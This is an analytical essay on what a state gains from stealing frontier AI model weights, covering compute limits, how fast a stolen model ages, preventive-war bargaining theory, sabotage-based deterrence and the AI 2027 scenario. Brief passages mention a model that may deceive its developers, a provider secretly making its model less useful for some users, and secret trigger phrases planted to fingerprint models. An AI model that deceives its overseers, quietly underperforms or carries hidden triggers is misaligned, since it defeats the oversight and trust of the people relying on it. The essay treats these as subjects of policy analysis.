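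Perhaps the closest precedent for the theft of AI weights is a case mentioned by Glitz and Meyersson. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire. Unlike most technology stolen in the past, silkworms reproduced themselves, and they made thread without anyone having to understand how. China kept its silkworms but lost its monopoly on producing silk, and Persia lost its monopoly on selling it to the West.

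The Byzantines still had to grow mulberry trees to feed the worms, but they already had workshops that wove imported silk. Several of their cities became major textile centres, and silk became one of the empire's most profitable goods.

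## What a stolen model adds to a state's power

A state that steals an AI model can gain its capability overnight, but it can run only as many copies as the chips in its data centres allow. The supply of mulberry leaves limited silkworm breeding in a similar way, but a state can grow more mulberry trees, whereas it has to manufacture or buy chips.

### Quality times copies

A simple measure makes the difference easier to see:

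AI strength = quality of the model × number of copies the state can run

Multiplying a model's quality by the number of copies is a simplification, because quality has no unit and a thousand copies of a mediocre model may fail at something that one copy of a good model can do. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) keeps the two factors apart and describes a nation's AI power by its total computing power and the number of frontier models it has. It compares this to air forces, where a small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. Multiplying the factors is cruder, but it shows that a theft changes the quality at once while hardly changing the number of copies.

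Suppose A has 60 percent of the world's compute, B has 6 percent and C has 0.5 percent. Their best models have qualities of 100, 80 and 50. Then B and C copy A's model.

| State | Share of compute | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 × 100 = 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 6 | 6 × 80 = 480 | 6 × 100 = 600 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

C has doubled its strength overnight. But with the same model, A runs ten times as many copies as B, which runs twelve times as many as C, so A is still 120 times as strong as C. C would have to double its data centres to double its strength again.

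C may gain less than this, because better models are often larger. If A's model needs twice as many chips per copy as C's old one, C can run only half as many copies and its strength stays at 25. The switch then helps C only with work that the old model could not do.

Moonshot ran into this limit with its own model, Kimi K3. When it launched the model in July 2026, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

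### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

Because Kimi K3's specifications are public, anyone can work out roughly how many chips one running copy needs. The chips have to hold all the weights in their fast memory. Moonshot AI states that the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the weights at 1,561 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the later H200 has 141:

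1,561 ÷ 80 = 19.5, so at least 20 H100s

1,561 ÷ 141 = 11.1, so at least 12 H200s

The chips also need memory for the conversations in progress, and they usually come in machines of eight. Hyperstack used four such machines, 32 H100s in all, and the model was ready for questions eleven minutes after the software started. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, reports that a single machine of eight newer Nvidia B300 chips is just large enough. In the team's tests on 16 similar chips, one user received 118 tokens per second, or 370 when a small second model predicted the next few tokens for the large one to check.

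These are close to the minimum. Nvidia's deployment guide uses 16 to 48 chips, depending on the type. Moonshot AI recommends groups of at least 64, because larger groups serve more users per chip.

Renting the 32 H100 chips for one copy of Kimi K3 costs $64 an hour from Hyperstack, or about $560,000 a year. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. One copy would therefore need about 45 kilowatts, as much as 35 to 40 American homes use on average.

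A medium-sized company could run such a copy, so a small state could certainly run a few. By the end of 2025, developers and cloud companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and C's 0.5 percent share of that would be 100,000. If C used all of them for Kimi K3, it could run about 3,100 copies, while B could run 37,500 and A 375,000. Each copy can also handle several conversations at once, up to 32 in one of vLLM's suggested configurations. At that limit, C would have about 100,000 AI workers, though each would work more slowly than if it had a copy to itself.

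C would have to divert those chips from all their other uses, and a stolen frontier model might be larger. If Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, as rumoured, C could run fewer than 900 copies of it.

### Why compute is a rooted resource

A government that wants to run more copies has to build or buy data centres, find electricity for them and obtain chips. Each of these takes time, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Clancy and Naugle note that a country with plenty of chips may still have to stop adding computing capacity because it lacks power or water. The newest chips produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, which many older data centres cannot provide.

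Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future, estimates that if European governments had decided in 2026 to build far more AI data centres, most of the new capacity would not have been ready until 2030 or 2031. Electricity is part of the reason, so the forecast suggests reusing former industrial sites that already have large grid connections.

Chip factories are even harder to build. They depend on a few suppliers of fast memory and on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The forecast puts the number of these machines at only about 700 worldwide by 2031. China has spent years trying to make its own AI chips, but *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's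 data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

An enemy can also destroy the data centres a state needs to run a stolen model. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has aimed drones at data centres. A state can store copies of the weights in many places, but it still needs working chips to run them.

Compute is nevertheless easier to move than land or population, because chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up chips that went missing from legal trade and adjusts for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely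 sales, which gives about 700,000. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

AI companies can also rent computing capacity from one another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. A thief could rent capacity too, but it would have to put the stolen model on someone else's computers, where the owner might notice it or a government might cut off the service.

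The quickest way for a state to run more copies is to reassign domestic chips from other work. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest was used to select advertisements and videos or to run smaller models. In an emergency, a government could order companies to use those chips to run its best model. The state with the most data centres would gain the most from this.

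### Who has the world's compute

Estimates of each country's share differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, and a later Epoch AI project uses customs records to trace where the chips went. Europe 2031 compares data centres by electrical power. IFP, an American think tank, estimates where chips are in use, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only the large machines in its own data set.

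| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Computing power, by owner | Over 70 percent for five companies alone | Just over 5 percent |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power since 2022, by destination | 72 percent | About 10 percent |
| Europe 2031 | Electrical power, by owner | Not given | About 11 percent |
| IFP | Computing power, by location | About 75 percent | Not given |
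| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Performance of machines in the data set | About 75 percent | 15 percent |

For China, much of the disagreement disappears once smuggled chips are included. Epoch AI's ownership figure leaves them out. Its smuggling study implies that China had acquired the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by legal purchase and its own production. Adding the smuggled chips gives:

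1.2 million + 0.66 million = 1.86 million

1.86 million ÷ 20 million = 9.3 percent

This is close to the 10 percent from customs records, although that figure also covers part of 2026. China's share would be about 7 percent with the lowest estimate of smuggling and about 14 percent with the highest. Europe 2031's figure is higher because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of work. As the forecast notes, this makes China's share of the power about twice its share of the computing.

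These figures for China exclude capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. The omission matters less for a stolen model that the thief wants to keep secret than it would for estimating how quickly those companies can train models.

The American share is similar whether measured by ownership or by location, but only by coincidence. Counting by ownership raises the share because American companies own data centres in other countries, but Epoch AI's figure of 71 percent covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and leaves out smaller American owners. In a crisis, the government of the country where a data centre stands could seize the building, but the owner might be able to shut down the software from abroad.

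Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity. At the end of 2025 it used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, more than all the chips China was known to have acquired legally. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's compute, so most European countries are nearer to C's position than to B's.

These shares change as the world's stock of AI compute grows. That stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If C bought no more compute for a year while the world's total tripled, its share would fall from 0.5 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

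### Work that needs few copies

The number of copies matters most for work that must be done in many places at once, such as reading intercepted messages or managing factories, and least when a single success is enough. An intruder needs to find a flaw in widely used software only once to exploit it on every computer running that software, until someone repairs the flaw. C's 3,100 copies could search a lot of code for such flaws.

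A can respond by using 120 times as many copies as C to find and repair flaws in its own software before C exploits them. But the extra copies help A less here than they would in a factory, because every hospital and power company in A must install the repairs, and C needs only one important flaw that A has missed.

Some research problems are similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an AI research problem, scored by how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the nine copies closed 97 percent using about $18,000 of compute. At Hyperstack's price, $18,000 would rent the chips for one copy of Kimi K3 for less than twelve days.

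Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. In another test, the model designed a small chip in 48 hours without help. At 118 tokens per second, a single stream would produce about 20 million tokens in that time, for which Moonshot would charge roughly $300, plus the cost of the text the model reads. These examples show how little compute a useful piece of research can take, although Moonshot chose them to advertise the model, and the chip was designed for a manufacturing process almost twenty years old.

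All three tasks took place on computers, where a model can quickly check whether an idea works. A new explosive or aircraft engine needs physical tests, and stealing a model does not give a state the laboratories to run them.

A few copies might also help C run more copies. Getting a model to work on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of Anthropic's engineers several months. In November 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown told investors that Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help (transcript in Willison, 2026). If C had a stockpile of Chinese chips that nobody had used for such a model, it could use the stolen model to get copies running on them. The theft would then also increase the second factor in the measure, but only as far as C's existing chips allowed.

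### How a stolen model ages

On the night of the theft, C has the same model as A. The next day A's developers are already working on a better one. If C's developers advance at a fraction r of A's speed, then after t months C is behind by:

gap = (1 − r) × t

China has lagged the United States by seven months on average since 2023. If C began with the same lag and its developers worked at half of A's speed, the gap would be half a month after one month, three months after six, and seven months after fourteen. By then C would be as far behind as it was before the theft. For any earlier lag L, this happens after:

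L ÷ (1 − r) months

If C had been three months behind before the theft, roughly the lag between the best American and Chinese models in December 2026, the theft's effect would last only six months. If C could move at four-fifths of A's speed, a seven-month lag would take 35 months to return. If C stole a new model every six months, it would never be more than three months behind, even at half speed.

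Following is easier than leading, so a country that keeps pace with the leader from seven months behind would probably slow down once it had the best model and no example to follow. This is why C is assumed to work at half speed. In Brown's account, Anthropic keeps finding "compute multipliers", better methods that reduce the compute a given model needs. With a fourfold multiplier, Anthropic can use 25 units of compute to train a model that once needed 100. C would have the finished model but none of these methods.

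The calculation measures only C's position relative to A. A stolen model that can check tax returns this year can check them just as well in five years. The model's value falls much faster in a contest, for example when A's newer model has found and repaired the flaws that the older one could have exploited.

### Reasons to doubt the value of stolen weights

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, gives several reasons why a thief might gain little. The thief could not make much money by selling access to the model, because a country like Russia lacks the chips and scale to offer it as cheaply as OpenAI does. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could release it and win the customers. The weights also reveal little about the research behind them, apart from the architecture.

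Selling the file itself would be more promising, since Banerjee thinks some governments might pay more than $100 million for it. But if open-weight models are only a few months behind, the buyer would be paying for only a few months' lead. The victim would probably improve its security afterwards, so the thief might get only one chance. The thief also couldn't safely publish the model or sell access to it, because developers can train a model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, then use that phrase to test whether a suspicious model is theirs.

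The argument about money matters little to a state, because states don't build air forces to make a profit. The comparison with open models is a much stronger argument. In the earlier example, C's strength rose from 25 to 50 because its own model was half as good as A's. If C had first downloaded an open-weight model with a quality of 90, its strength would already have been 45, and the theft would have added only 5. Open models most weaken the case for stealing a released model in states that have no AI developers, because those states can download a model almost as good without any risk.

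Banerjee also considers what a thief could do after removing a model's safeguards, such as conduct mass surveillance or develop weapons. Here too, the stolen model should be compared with an open one, because users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The theft adds only the dangerous abilities that the frontier model has and the open model lacks. In hacking, that difference can be large for a few months.

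The main exception is an unreleased model. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is internally using a future model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leader.

### A model that speeds up research

The effect of such a multiplier is less simple than it looks, because A has the model too. Let m be the factor by which it speeds up research. A's developers then advance m months' worth of ordinary progress each month. Without the theft C advances r, and with it C advances r × m. If C starts seven months behind and works at half of A's speed, the gaps after a year are:

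| Multiplier | Gap with the theft | Gap without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 61 months | 31 months |

All of these figures are in months of progress at the old speed. With a multiplier of five, the stolen model becomes outdated five times as fast, and C returns to its old seven-month lag in less than three months. Yet the theft is worth more than four times as much to C, because without it C would fall behind so quickly. The table overstates the benefit if C's own models, or open ones, already speed up its research. Moonshot, for example, says an early version of Kimi K3 did most of its team's work on making chips run the model efficiently.

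To overtake A, C would have to use the model better than A does, which could happen if A limited its own use. Suppose A's developers kept to twice their old speed for safety, while C used the full multiplier of five. C would then make 2.5 months of progress each month, compared with two for A. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Such a slowdown would make theft more valuable to any state that did not take part.

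The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI speeds up research by a factor well below five. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled. Claude was already writing most of the company's code, but writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount, because someone still has to decide what to test, wait for the results and check them.

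A month later, Anthropic published a more detailed measure. Its staff collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how much of it AI did. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely by itself.

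If the 26 percent of the work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real factor may be higher because Claude also helps with the rest, but the calculation shows how AI can lead a large share of the work and still speed it up only modestly. The speed at which that share is growing is more worrying. If AI came to lead 90 percent of the work, the same calculation would give a factor of ten. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

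C could not have gotten all of this help as a customer. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would secretly make its Fable 5 model less useful for work on rival frontier models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of requests. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested, but it could not have applied such a policy to a stolen copy.

But speeding up research takes a lot of compute. By late August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using about $600 worth of AI a day, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. A thousand researchers at that rate would use about $220 million worth a year, not counting the experiments they design. With few chips, C would get less than the full multiplier from the same model.

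This limit becomes more important as people do less of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only compute limits the pace. If progress were proportional to compute, B would advance at a tenth of A's speed even with an identical model. In practice B might do better than that, because a clever idea can sometimes replace a large experiment. But at the proportional rate, C, with 0.5 percent of the world's compute to A's 60 percent, would need ten years to do what A could do in a month.

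## Sudden shifts in power and the risk of war

With few chips, C would gain little from a stolen model for most purposes. A's leaders might still react strongly to the theft, because governments also fight over the power they expect a rival to have later. But war wastes lives and money. Two governments that agree about who would win could avoid that waste by dividing whatever they dispute roughly as a war would.

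Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement that avoids war. One is that states hide their strength or willingness to fight, so each side misjudges what the other would accept. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a settlement they would prefer to war, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

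Suppose state C is weak today and will be strong tomorrow. C may sincerely promise state A not to use its new strength to demand more, but tomorrow it will have good reason to break the promise, and no court can force a state to keep it. A may therefore fight while it is still likely to win.

On Fearon's account, A fears the peace it would have to accept once C had grown stronger, even if A does not expect C to attack. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States fought because control of so much oil would have given Iraq a strong position in every later negotiation, not because it expected Iraq to invade America.

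In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise once its army was stronger. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia, and the fear of later decline made them more willing to risk war. Fearon does not claim that this fear caused the First World War by itself.

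### How large a shift leads to war

Suppose A and C dispute something worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and both days count equally. A war destroys a tenth of it, and the winner keeps the rest. C would win a war today with a probability of 0.1, so A would win with a probability of 0.9. If A fights now, it can expect:

0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62

If A keeps the peace, the most C can give it today is everything in dispute, worth 1. Tomorrow C will have a better chance of winning, q, and could expect 0.9 × q from a war. C will accept nothing less, so peace gives A at most:

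1 + (1 − 0.9 × q) = 2 − 0.9 × q

This is less than 1.62 if q is above about 0.42. War therefore follows if C's chance rises by more than about 0.32.

| Rise in C's chance of winning | C's chance tomorrow | Most that peace can give A | What A expects from fighting now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.73 | 1.62 | Peace is possible |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.62 | War |

With a rise of 0.7, both sides would do better under a settlement that bound C to take just 0.3 tomorrow than in a war today. C would get 0.3, compared with the 0.18 it expects from war, and A would get 1.7. But C could get 0.72 tomorrow by threatening to fight, so A does not believe C's offer to take only 0.3.

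Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when the amount the rising state could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two states would save by avoiding war. In the example, they would save 0.2. With a rise of 0.7, the amount C could secure by force grows by 0.54, from 0.18 to 0.72, so bargaining fails. With a rise of 0.2, it grows by only 0.09.

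The risk of war also depends on how long the shift in power lasts. In Powell's version, the new balance of power is permanent. If both governments care about later periods almost as much as the present one, and fighting destroys a tenth of what is in dispute, a rise of only 0.11 in C's probability of winning is enough to cause war. The most C can give A today is everything in dispute in the present period, while A's losses continue in every later period.

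A stolen model can be dangerous partly because it becomes outdated. Once C's leaders have the model, they become the side that expects to decline, so they have a reason to use their advantage before A's next model removes it.

All of this requires a large shift in the chance of winning a war, and most thefts would not cause such a shift. In the earlier example, A could still do 120 times as much AI work as C after the theft. The most likely exceptions are the theft of a model that lets C disable A's defences by exploiting a few software flaws, and the theft of an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research.

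### Secret thefts and detected ones

If C steals a model without A noticing, A has no reason to start a preventive war. By the time A finds out, C may have been using the model for months. A can then no longer prevent the shift in power and can only negotiate with a stronger C.

However, secrecy can cause a war for Fearon's other reason. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and had a plan to exploit it. Fearon points out that Japan could not use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians would not have believed mere announcements, and explaining the plan would have helped them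 defeat it.

C would have the same difficulty with a stolen model that had found flaws in A's power grid. If C revealed the flaws to prove its strength, A's engineers would repair them. If C kept quiet, A might keep making demands based on the old balance of power, until C decided to fight.

If A detects a theft while it is happening, the danger is different. C has the file but has not yet installed the model on many chips, connected it to its own software or taught its officers to use it. C's chance of winning is still low, but A's leaders expect it to rise. For some days or weeks, A is in the position of the declining state in the example.

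A's leaders would probably first look for flaws in their own networks and try to disrupt C's computers. They could also attack C's data centres. The stolen file would survive, but C might need years to replace the chips, and would lose most of the economic and military benefit in the meantime. The attack would do much less to stop C from hacking, which needs only a few copies of the model.

### Acting on suspicion

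A often would not know whether a theft had occurred. Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine this kind of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its armed forces rather than from economic growth it cannot control. If rivals can see such an investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

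Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American and British forces searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The worked example shows how strong a suspicion has to be. Suppose A does not know whether C has stolen a model that will raise its chance of winning to 0.8. If C has it, peace gives A at most 1.28. If C does not, peace gives A at most 1.82, because C could expect 0.18 from fighting today. If s is the probability that C has the model, A can expect from peace at most:

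1.82 − 0.54 × s

This falls below 1.62 when s is more than about 0.37. In other words, A may attack although it thinks C is probably innocent.

If C were innocent, it would struggle to prove it. A government accused of building a nuclear weapon can admit inspectors to its reactors and enrichment plants, although Iraq admitted inspectors and was still invaded in 2003. But nobody can inspect every drive in a country, so C would have no way to show that it does not have a particular file. C could let inspectors see what its large data centres were running, which would at least show that it was not using the model on a large scale.

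Both calculations assume that war does fairly little damage and settles the dispute. If a war destroyed half of what the states were fighting over, fighting would give A only 0.9, while peace could give it at least 1.5 even if C were certain to win tomorrow. No theft could then make a preventive war worthwhile. A war between nuclear powers would probably be far more destructive than that, so suspicion alone is more likely to lead to arrests, sanctions and sabotage than to war. A weak state without nuclear weapons has more to fear from a suspicious great power.

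### How copying can remove a reason for war

Like the thief, the leader in AI may be a rising state, which gives the laggard a motive for preventive war. Suppose the leader, A, is training a model that would raise its probability of defeating the laggard, B, by 0.7. B may want to attack before A finishes. If B's spies can copy the model within a few months, however, A's probability may rise by only 0.2, and B has less reason to attack early.

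Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the view that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. They add that leaders who fear a first strike may react too quickly in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. The trailing state would therefore have to be confident in its spies before the crisis began. Even a copy of the leading state's AI would not make the two states equal. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects weak security to keep other states close behind the United States, with computing power as their main limit.

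*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In a nuclear standoff, a state can wait because it could still retaliate after being attacked. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, offers no such safety, because the winner would dominate in every field and the loser would get almost nothing. This assumes that the loser cannot soon obtain the same AI and that AI can neutralise the loser's nuclear weapons. In a more recent essay cited by Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts the second assumption, arguing that states could use countermeasures to defeat efforts to neutralise their weapons. If the first assumption is also wrong, coming second is much less dangerous.

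A leader could even share its model on purpose. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because this can save it from attack. European governments once did something similar with land, expecting a power that gained territory to let the others make compensating gains.

A would keep a model it shared with B, whereas it would lose any land it gave up, but A would have to worry about what B did with the weights. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealed chips that could solve this. B would run A's model on its own chips, and A could neither monitor B's use nor cut it off. The chips would stop B from extracting the model, changing it or passing it on. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but engineers have yet to make enclosures that can withstand a determined state.

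The prospect of easy copying that reassures B might alarm A, since a leader can also go to war to stay ahead. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If they are right, easy copying strengthens the motive more likely to lead to an attack, preserving a monopoly, even as it weakens the other.

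The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat reassuring. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not do so. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing project. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's argument to AI far beyond human ability, argues that the risk of war is significant. Much of the disagreement is about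 how powerful such AI would be, which nobody can yet measure.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using states' fear of being overtaken to deter any of them from seeking dominance through AI. They expect rivals to disable any project with that aim, so a government that foresees this will not attempt one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

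The rivals' spies can read developers' messages, and hackers or insiders can secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. More drastic options are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could hardly protect itself against all of this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

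They list the theft of model weights alongside covert sabotage. Theft does not slow the leader down, but it ends the leader's sole possession of the model. Unlike sabotaging a training run, it also creates another copy that someone else can steal.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could overlook. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on sabotage, which has to happen before the danger has fully developed, when rivals may disagree about whether it exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal admits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* discusses an older proposal to bomb rogue data centres, which assumed that states could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. MAIM needs both conditions too. In *Promoting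 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher objects that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could make the necessary strikes without using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival, so governments can only choose how well they manage the threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that states can get better at monitoring rivals' projects and at sabotaging them. These arguments respond well to doubts about whether sabotage could work, but less well to doubts about whether a state would carry out the threat, because an American president would still have to believe that Beijing would bomb a data centre and risk nuclear war.

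The proposal's security requirements also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, but deterrence works only if the superpowers can sabotage one another's projects. RAND's fourth security level would roughly meet both requirements, since it keeps out all but the largest state operations. But an intruder who can corrupt a model's weights can often copy them too.

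If the companies closed this gap, they would also rule out the mildest forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to a race, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the arrangement would become dangerously unstable if missiles were the only threat left. Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, suggests, by contrast, that the United States and China might each benefit if both had strong security, much as each would rather have the other's nuclear weapons under firm control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries develop, without trying to slow anyone's progress.

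Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) offers little help after a model has been stolen. Saboteurs can interrupt a training run that takes months in a building visible from space, but a thief with a trained model doesn't need a training run.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of such a theft appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By early 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which it keeps for its own use and which triples the speed of the company's research on better training methods.

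In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a heavily protected site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, but no war follows, and DeepCent remains behind because it has fewer chips. The theft matters more months later, when American officials have to decide whether to slow development of a model that may be deceiving its developers. DeepCent is only about two months behind, and in one of the two endings the officials decide to continue.

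In the scenario, the theft happens in February 2027, so the central prediction cannot yet be checked. Some of the scenario's assumptions have held up better than others.

| Assumption in the scenario | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute | About 10 percent, including smuggled chips |
| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | About three months on public benchmarks |
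| AI triples the pace of the leader's research by early 2027 | Anthropic did not believe in August that its pace had doubled |
| The leader keeps its best model to itself | Partly true, as companies restrict some models and delay others |
| China brings its leading developers together in one national project | They remain separate companies, and most publish their weights |

Such a theft is plausible, since leading companies could not yet stop the most capable states from stealing their models when RAND assessed them in 2024. But on these figures the thief would gain less than in the scenario, because it would start closer to the leader and the stolen model would speed up its research by a smaller factor. The gap and the speedup could both change quickly if AI took over much more of the research.

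### How long "overnight" takes

AI capability can be copied overnight, but the effects on a state's power take longer. The political effects depend on when other governments find out. The times below are rough estimates.

| Stage | Likely time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Hours to days, after weeks or months of preparation | The size of the file and the need to avoid attention |
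| Running the first copy | Minutes to weeks | Whether C's chips and software suit the model |
| Using a few copies for hacking or research | Days to months | The skill of a small team |
| Filling C's existing data centres with copies | Weeks to months | How quickly C can stop other work |
| Changing C's armed forces and economy | Years | Training, new equipment and more chips |
| Political reaction | Hours to months after discovery | How sure other governments are, and how much they fear the model |

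The third stage poses the greatest risk of a sudden military shift. A small team might find a serious flaw in A's networks in its first week with the model. But C would also need access to important targets and a plan to benefit from the damage, and A's other forces would remain intact.

Political reactions have sometimes been fast. An American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and the two governments settled the crisis two weeks later. The reaction to the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, was slower. An American aircraft picked up radioactive traces within days, and President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September, but he did not order work on a hydrogen bomb until the end of January 1950. In both cases the evidence was physical, and experts could agree on what it meant.

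Evidence of a stolen model would be harder to interpret, and there might be less time to interpret it. Brundage points out that the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A's government might learn one morning that C had copied A's best model the night before. Before C had used the model, A's generals could ask that afternoon for permission to attack, and B could start treating C as a stronger power.

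## Whether easy spread helps or hurts mutual checking

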